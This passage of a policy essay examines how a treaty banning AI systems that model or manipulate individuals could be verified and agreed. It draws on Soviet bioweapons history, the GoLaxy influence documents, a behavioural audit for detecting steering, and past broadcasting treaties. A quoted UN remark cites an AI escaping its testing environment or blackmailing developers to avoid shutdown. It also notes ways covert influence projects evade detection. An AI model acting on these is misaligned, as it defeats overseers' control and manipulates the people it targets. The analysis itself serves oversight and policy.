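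Large trials on people are probably the most useful sign that someone is developing an influence system. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of conversations to train their model for choosing replies, and a covert project that wanted its own data would have to find thousands of participants. Survey companies and recruitment websites might notice a client who kept paying people to argue about a foreign election. But a platform can run a trial of that size on its users without telling them, a state can experiment on its own population, and anyone can train on published results. If digital twins become good enough to replace human participants, trials will become a less useful signal.

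Intelligence agencies could intercept messages or get into a laboratory's computers, which inspectors can't do, but their record with small programmes is poor. Before the 1991 war, analysts looked for Iraqi germ factories by their fences, guard towers and air-handling equipment. They failed to identify Al Hakam, which Iraq had built specially to make biological weapons, and coalition bombs destroyed a baby milk plant that had nothing to do with the programme. Satellite images would be even less useful for finding an AI laboratory, because it has fewer features visible from outside.

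The last place to look is among the people the system targets. In the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, the evidence came from the patients. For AI, it could come from a platform that finds hundreds of accounts under common control, or from voters who discover that the same stranger has befriended all of them. But many targets will never compare their experiences, and manipulation has no symptom as specific as those of inhaled anthrax.

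### Informants

Insiders have revealed more than any other source. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in 1992, after Pasechnik, and described the programme's genetic engineering and its plans for using the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that historians learned far more from interviews with former scientists and others than from declassified records.

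Soviet secrecy was designed to prevent scientists from exposing secret work. Few scientists knew everything that went on even in their own institute, so most could have revealed only a fragment. Those who objected had no newspaper or politician to tell. In Iraq, scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they talked.

A small AI project has fewer potential whistleblowers, but each is likely to know more. One engineer could probably describe the whole system and might be able to smuggle out a copy.

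Article IX of a draft treaty against superintelligence on the website If Anyone Builds It covers verifying limits on research, and drafters of a ban could adapt it. Under the article, an international agency could interview researchers who used to work on forbidden topics or now work on related ones. It could track their whereabouts and employers, and place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research. Each country would also set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident.

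Interviews would suit a ban on AI that models or influences people, because they can work without chips or special buildings to inspect. Tracking people with relevant skills would suit it less well. Relatively few people can build a leading AI model, but a great many can fine-tune a small one or have a degree in psychology, and tracking them all would itself be a serious intrusion.

Article IX doesn't protect informants, and the researcher's own government runs its channel for reporting accidents. That channel works if a company is cheating and the government wants to know. If the government is cheating, a scientist needs a way to contact the international agency directly, immunity for revealing state secrets to it, and somewhere safe for their family to live. Interviewers would also have to see people alone and interview many who know nothing, so that an invitation didn't mark anyone as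 a suspect.

Informants also need someone competent to listen. Popov waited eight years in America before intelligence officials questioned him, and one of Alibek's scientific debriefers dismissed his account of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy". Believing a false informant did far more damage. In 2002 American intelligence agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active germ weapons programme. Their claim about mobile laboratories rested on a single defector, codenamed Curveball, and helped make the case for invading Iraq. Investigators found neither the laboratories nor an active programme. A treaty body should therefore treat one person's testimony as a reason to inspect but never as proof.

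### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages in Chinese that appeared to be internal documents of GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Goldstein pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were, then took them to Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin. Benson was sceptical at first.

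The documents describe an influence system that builds psychological profiles of individuals from social media posts. GoLaxy gathers huge numbers of posts, including 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Chinese language model DeepSeek then runs invented online characters that adapt to each person they talk to. The documents indicate that these characters were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States.

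The company had also built files on American politicians. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports files on at least 117 sitting lawmakers and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The Record describes the 117 as Republican members of Congress.

In an essay by Goldstein and Benson in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), a GoLaxy representative said the company provided business intelligence and denied that it had developed a bot network or tools for psychologically profiling individuals, or that it was under any government's authority. The documents link the company to Chinese military and civilian intelligence. When the New York Times asked GoLaxy for comment, pages began to disappear from its website, including a section on its relationships with government. The deletions look suspicious, but a company with nothing to hide might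 also panic and remove pages after an inquiry from a foreign newspaper.

Vanderbilt has put the papers online as *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, so others can check them. If they are genuine, they are good evidence of what GoLaxy was trying to build, but weaker evidence of what it had achieved, because a company that wants government contracts has reasons to exaggerate. They don't show that the system changed anyone's mind. It is also unclear how well the profiles predicted anything. In the experiments by Di Cursi and colleagues, Facebook posts predicted personality poorly.

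None of the signals in the previous sections exposed GoLaxy, though it had nearly 1,000 employees. It took much of its data from public posts, and monitoring chips would probably not have found it because it could use a language model that someone else had trained. It came to light because someone, by accident or on purpose, left its documents where an outsider could read them. A treaty body with those documents would have had ample grounds to request an inspection, but China could have refused.

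GoLaxy may be easier to find than a purely state-run project. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes it as one of several for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. Unlike a Soviet institute in a closed city, these firms have to impress customers, so they produce brochures, websites and slides.

### Looking for steering in people's behaviour

If nobody discloses a hidden system, inspectors could look for its effects in its targets' behaviour. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that builds on the kind of experiment Dezfouli and colleagues ran, in which an AI adversary steered players towards one of two squares by controlling their rewards. The audit tries to detect such an adversary from the players' choices.

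The auditor first fits a small neural network to each person's record of choices and rewards. The network stores what has happened so far in only four numbers, called hidden units, so researchers can work out what it is doing. The auditor then uses it to predict how the person's preference would change if they kept choosing the same option and never got a reward. The preference would shift and eventually settle at some value, called a fixed point. The auditor compares this value with the range found in people whom nobody is steering, and flags anyone who has drifted outside it.

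In the two-option task, the fixed point in log-odds was −0.24 in normal play, a 44 percent chance of choosing an option that never gave a reward, and +1.11 against the adversary, a 75 percent chance. People normally drifted slightly away from that option, but after steering they would keep returning to it. A change this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. In the second task, in which people respond to some symbols and hold back for others, the fixed point for holding back moved from −2.81 to +1.32.

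These are large shifts in the fitted network, but they do not necessarily mean large shifts in behaviour. In Dezfouli's version of the second task, the adversary had only a small effect on the number of mistakes. A fixed point describes where someone would end up if the same thing happened to them over and over, which is not what happens in a real game.

Both tasks are also simple laboratory games with a clear reward after each choice. A social media feed offers thousands of options, and nobody knows exactly what counts as a reward for scrolling. People's habits change when they lose a job or have a baby, and an audit could mistake those changes for steering. The audit would also need a sample of people whom nobody is steering, which may be impossible to find among users of a feed that has been optimised for years. The reported results are differences between groups, but an inspector needs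 to know how often the audit would wrongly flag an individual.

In the audit, a person's fixed point before the game also predicted their susceptibility to the adversary, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 percent who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. George and colleagues suggest using this to identify people at risk before any manipulation begins, but a manipulator could use it to choose targets. Because the audit consists of fitting a predictive model to every user, a modelling ban would have to exempt its inspectors.

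Above all, the audit needs access to logs. A hidden operator won't provide them, so auditors would have to use records from the platforms where the operator's targets spend their time. They could then find that something was steering people without learning who was responsible.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose there are 10,000 AI systems that could be breaking the treaty, and 10 of them are. Inspectors have a test that flags 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. That is probably better than any test described so far. It would flag

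10 × 0.95 = 9.5 violators, and 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5 innocent systems

Only 9.5 of the 509 flags, or about 2 percent, would be correct. At the OPCW's rate of 241 industrial inspections a year, checking every flag would take more than two years. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag at most about one compliant system in 1,000.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first. This table shows what happens when inspectors apply further tests of the same quality to the systems that are still under suspicion:

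| Tests failed | Violators still flagged | Innocent systems still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| Two | 9.0 | 25.0 | 27% |
| Three | 8.6 | 1.2 | 87% |

The false alarms would overlap. An advertising company buys personal data, hires psychologists and runs large trials, all for the same legal reason, so it would set off three alarms. An alarm from data purchases together with a tip from an employee would be much more informative, because an innocent company that sets off the first is not especially likely to prompt the second.

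Inspectors could also start with a shorter list. Suppose that intelligence and informants point to 200 systems, including 8 of the 10 violators. The other two violators would escape detection, but the same test would flag, on average, 7.6 violators and 9.6 innocent systems, so 44 percent of the flags would be correct after a single test.

The 95 percent figure is also optimistic because it depends on violators behaving the same whether or not they know about the test. The Soviet Union let British and American experts visit some of its germ laboratories in the early 1990s, after staff had memorised cover stories and hidden whatever they could move. The visitors still saw explosive test chambers and far more safety equipment than the supposed research required. Files are much easier to move than a test chamber, so visitors to an AI laboratory might find only ordinary computers and staff who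 say they work on advertising.

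## Whether states would agree and comply

Inspectors would probably miss many hidden systems, so a ban on AI that models or influences people would work only if most governments wanted to comply. States have made two earlier agreements to limit foreign influence on their populations. The first, from 1936, prohibits certain radio broadcasts and is still in force, but has had almost no effect. China, Russia and four Central Asian countries signed the second in 2009, but Western governments rejected their attempt to spread its ideas through the UN.

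### The radio treaty of 1936

By the 1930s, Germany and the Soviet Union were using radio to broadcast aggressive propaganda directly to people in other countries. The *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936), a League of Nations treaty, requires members to stop stations on their territory from inciting war against another member or disorder inside it. Members must also stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding if the broadcaster knows, or should know, that they are false. These rules cover both private and government stations. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for contractors like GoLaxy, because funding a company doesn't usually make a state responsible for its actions under international law.

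The treaty left most propaganda legal. Viscount Cranborne, who had signed it for Britain, told Parliament that its articles on accuracy "do not affect the right of propaganda" and prohibit only "falsehoods on questions of fact" (Hansard, 1937). The treaty therefore resembled the narrowest kind of influence ban, in which states promise not to send one another's citizens fabricated evidence but may still try to persuade them.

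By March 1938, 28 countries had signed and eight had ratified or acceded, according to the prime minister's answer in Hansard (1938). Germany, Italy and Japan had not signed. The Soviet Union signed but didn't ratify, and the United States stayed out because of its free speech protections. When the treaty took effect that April, it bound countries such as Britain, Denmark and Luxembourg, whose broadcasts had not been the main problem.

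The Soviet Union did not ratify the *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* until 1982, when it was jamming Western stations that broadcast in Russian and accusing them of interference. According to the UN Treaty Collection, it refused compulsory arbitration and kept the right to take "any measures to preserve its interests". Several of its allies joined on similar terms. East Germany did not expect to change any of its laws.

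France, Australia and Britain left in 1984 and 1985. Two months before Britain gave notice, a minister complained about Soviet jamming of the BBC (Hansard, 1985), so Britain probably wanted to deny the Soviet Union a legal argument against Western broadcasts. The reasons for the other departures are less clear. France said its new broadcasting law seemed incompatible with the treaty, and the Netherlands had given notice 18 days before the Soviet ratification arrived.

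More than thirty states, including Russia, still belong to the treaty, but none appears to have ever brought a case under it, even though a radio treaty should be easy to police because anyone with a receiver can hear a violation. A private message from a chatbot posing as a neighbour is much harder to find and trace. The treaty's history suggests that an AI ban would first attract states with little to give up, and that a more powerful state might join later mainly to accuse its rivals.

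### Information war

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's 2009 treaty, the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, comes closer to describing the problem. It defines "information war" to include "psychologically manipulating masses of the population to destabilize society and the State". The organisation is a regional security group whose members at the time were China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

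This definition depends on the sender's aim and doesn't require deception. The treaty also lists information that harms another state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" as a threat, and gives "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state" as an example. A government could easily apply that to an accurate foreign report about corruption.

The members' promises are modest. They agree to consult about twice a year, to develop international rules against "information weapons", and not to attack one another's information resources. Members may withhold information if sharing it might harm their national interests. The treaty provides for no inspectors. Members settle disputes by negotiation and can withdraw on 90 days' notice.

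In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct at the UN, based on similar ideas. It asked states to help curb information that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, traces these ideas to 1999, when Russia listed "unauthorized transboundary influence through information" among the main threats to information security.

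The proposal came months after protesters in the Arab world had used social media to organise against their governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and Information vs. Cyber Security* explains that American officials wanted to protect computers and networks, whereas "information security" also covered the danger that free information poses to an authoritarian government. British foreign secretary William Hague told a conference in London that blocking Facebook and imprisoning bloggers had not made Tunisia, Egypt or Libya stable (Taipei Times (2011)). Firstpost's *UK, U.S. talk tough on web freedom at cyber talks* reports that Western governments faced accusations of double standards. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made such accusations more credible in 2013.

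The sponsors revised the code in 2015. McKune's line-by-line comparison shows that they removed the words about the spiritual and cultural environment and added a pledge not to use technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs. They also replaced a reference to national laws with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but mostly quoted the part that allows limits on free expression. The code didn't mention privacy, so a government could have followed it while building models of all its citizens.

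The code made no progress at the UN. One UN expert group "noted" the first version, and a later UN report said only that "attention was drawn" to the second. The disagreement continued in later talks, where Russia and China still asked for action against "false or distorted news", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The word "distorted" matters because the 1936 treaty covers only false statements, while true but slanted reporting could also count as distorted.

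China and Russia might therefore readily sign an AI influence ban if each government could decide which foreign information was destabilising. Western governments would be more likely to sign one that covered only methods, such as using AI to impersonate another country's citizens. Both sides say they object to covert manipulation from abroad, so a ban on impersonation might be possible. The two precedents give much less reason to expect a modelling ban, since neither limited what a government may predict about anyone.

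### Kallisti and its rivals

DARPA, the American military's research agency, wants AI to help officials predict and influence other countries' decisions. Its December 2024 notice, *Theory of Mind*, is named after the psychological term for working out what others believe and want. The agency hoped to model how adversaries see their situation, predict what they would do next, and let officials simulate many possible actions. Keller (2025) reports in *Wanted* that DARPA asked for proposals two months later, under the name Kallisti, for a 30-month programme.

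DARPA says the purpose of Kallisti is to find better strategies for "deterring or incentivizing" adversaries. Simile's customers do much the same with a reminder, but officials would be choosing among sanctions, troop movements and offers. An influence ban would leave Kallisti legal unless officials used it to deceive or exploit someone. A modelling ban might not cover it either, because an "adversary" can be a whole government or army instead of an identified person. But in a country where one leader makes the important decisions, a model of the adversary could be nearly the same as a model of that leader.

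DARPA also wants to prevent "unwanted escalation", which would benefit both sides. China and Russia may disagree, and they could describe Kallisti as preparation for information war, because the 2009 treaty's definition of the term also includes forcing a state to make decisions in its opponent's interest.

Soviet and Russian military writers have discussed "reflexive control" since the 1960s. The term means giving an opponent information that leads him to choose what you want. Chinese military writers use "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to shape how an enemy thinks and decides. These doctrines show an interest in similar goals, but don't prove that either country has an AI programme like Kallisti. The GoLaxy documents, if genuine, are more direct evidence about China.

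### When a promise would hold

The earlier example of two rival states assumed that each gains 3 units from manipulating the other's voters and loses 5 when the other does the same. Suppose these are yearly figures, and that each state keeps its promise until it discovers that the other has cheated, then goes back to manipulation for good. A cheat gets 3 units a year until the other state finds out and −2 a year afterwards, while a state that complies gets 0. If a government values each year at d times the year before, and discovery takes T years, complying is better when

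3(1 − d^T) < 2d^T, or d^T > 0.6

A patient government (d = 0.9) would comply if it expected discovery within about 4.8 years, but one worried mainly about the next election (d = 0.7) would comply only if it expected discovery within about 1.4 years. The West took 16 years to get convincing evidence about Biopreparat.

The threat of retaliation also has to be believable. A democracy may not want to deceive foreign voters even after catching another country deceiving its own, in which case the cheating country loses nothing. A country that blocks foreign websites might lose only 2 units from manipulation instead of 5. It would then gain 3 − 2 = 1 unit a year from mutual manipulation, so it would do better with no treaty. China blocks many foreign websites, but its proposals at the UN suggest it still thinks foreign information could do it serious harm.

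### The diplomacy of late 2026

AI has been a major subject of diplomacy since the summer, but mostly because of superintelligence, weapons and the risk of losing control. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked countries that host AI companies or supply them to agree on red lines. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, quotes him as saying that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. His example was about keeping control of AI, although blackmail is also a way to influence a person. He also called for independent verification of AI safety (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026), and a ban on influence systems would need independent verification too.

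On 24 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that AI had "turbocharged the spread of falsehoods". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted technology companies to detect disinformation campaigns and also wanted common methods for evaluating and verifying AI risks. He asked for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but did not propose a ban on modelling individuals.

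Six days later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these announced aims concerns manipulation or the modelling of individual minds, although a duty to disclose incidents could cover influence campaigns.

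The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither statement mentions manipulation, but the promise of human control gives diplomats a reason to bring it up, because a president who acts on evidence faked by an AI does not really control the decision.

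The UN already has places to discuss such a ban. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, and a new scientific panel on AI. It also notes that in 2021 the UN human rights office recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. The recommendation could cover systems that violate freedom of thought, but governments have no duty to follow it.

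Lawyers might make progress without a new treaty. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh also belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of experts who have published statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, including those against elections. The group plans to address AI too, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. International law already forbids states from interfering coercively in each other's affairs, but lawyers disagree about whether lying to voters is coercive. If states agreed that it is, covert AI deception in a foreign election would be illegal under existing law, though honest persuasion and prediction would remain legal.

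Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. A crisis caused by manipulation might not have that effect, because the losers of an election would blame AI and the winners, now in government, would have strong reason to deny it. Practical problems would remain even if everyone recognised the crisis. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that states negotiating in good faith could still object to intrusive monitoring of their own AI systems.

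### Narrower agreements

States could start with something smaller than a full treaty. This table compares the options.

| Agreement | What it would restrict | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | All prohibited modelling or manipulation | The major powers | Hard to define and check |
| Ban on covertly targeting officials | AI manipulation of a few thousand people | Pairs of rival states | Leaves voters unprotected |
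| Shared norms | Whatever states can agree on | As many states as possible | No penalty for breaking them |
| Market-access rules | Products that companies sell openly | One large market | Doesn't reach secret state projects |

One advantage of a ban on covertly targeting officials is that its negotiators would benefit from it. It could begin with officials who control nuclear weapons, since a fake message to one of them might start a war that neither side wants. Each country could check its own officials' messages for signs of manipulation, so foreign inspectors would not have to read them. The ban would have to cover manipulation but not prediction, because governments have always studied foreign leaders and are unlikely to stop. Manipulation would also be hard to separate from ordinary espionage, which often relies on deceiving officials, so intelligence services would object to the ban.

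Shared norms are easier to agree on. ClearanceJobs' *International community of 25 states agree to a cyberspace accord* (2021) reports that the United States, Russia, China and 22 other states agreed in 2021 on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Those norms deal mainly with cyberattacks, which the three powers disagreed about less than they did about information. A norm against AI impersonation would give a victim state something to cite when it exposed a campaign, but it would rarely stop a government that expected to escape blame.

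A modest aim doesn't guarantee a treaty wide support, however. A 1953 treaty only gives a state the right to have its reply to a false or distorted news report passed on to the press in other member countries. By 2018 it had just 17 parties, and no state had used it.

Governments can set market-access rules without agreement from rivals. The EU could require chatbot companies, including foreign ones, to pass an independent test for manipulation before selling there. Most large companies would probably comply to keep their European customers, as Skladany expects foreign developers to do with American datarails. Several markets could recognise the same test so that companies took it only once. These rules would constrain Simile and its competitors more than GoLaxy or Kallisti, and countries left out of the arrangement might call it protectionism.

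### Signs of willingness

Almost any government can support human control of AI in a speech, because a speech doesn't require it to give anything up. Giving up something it wants would be better evidence of commitment. The United States could publicly rule out using Kallisti to deceive foreign officials or civilians, and let Congress check. China and Russia could accept a text that protects true statements even when they embarrass a government. Any major power could agree to one narrow prohibition that also binds its intelligence services, with no national security exemption like the one in the Council of Europe's convention.

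Accepting binding arbitration would also be a good sign, since the Soviet Union and its allies refused it in the radio treaty. So would a real attempt to resolve an accusation. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. If one country used it to report a suspected influence campaign, and the other investigated and shut the campaign down, that would be stronger evidence than another declaration. The Manchester Compact will be an earlier and easier test. By the end of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, it should be clear whether governments are willing even to mention manipulation in it.
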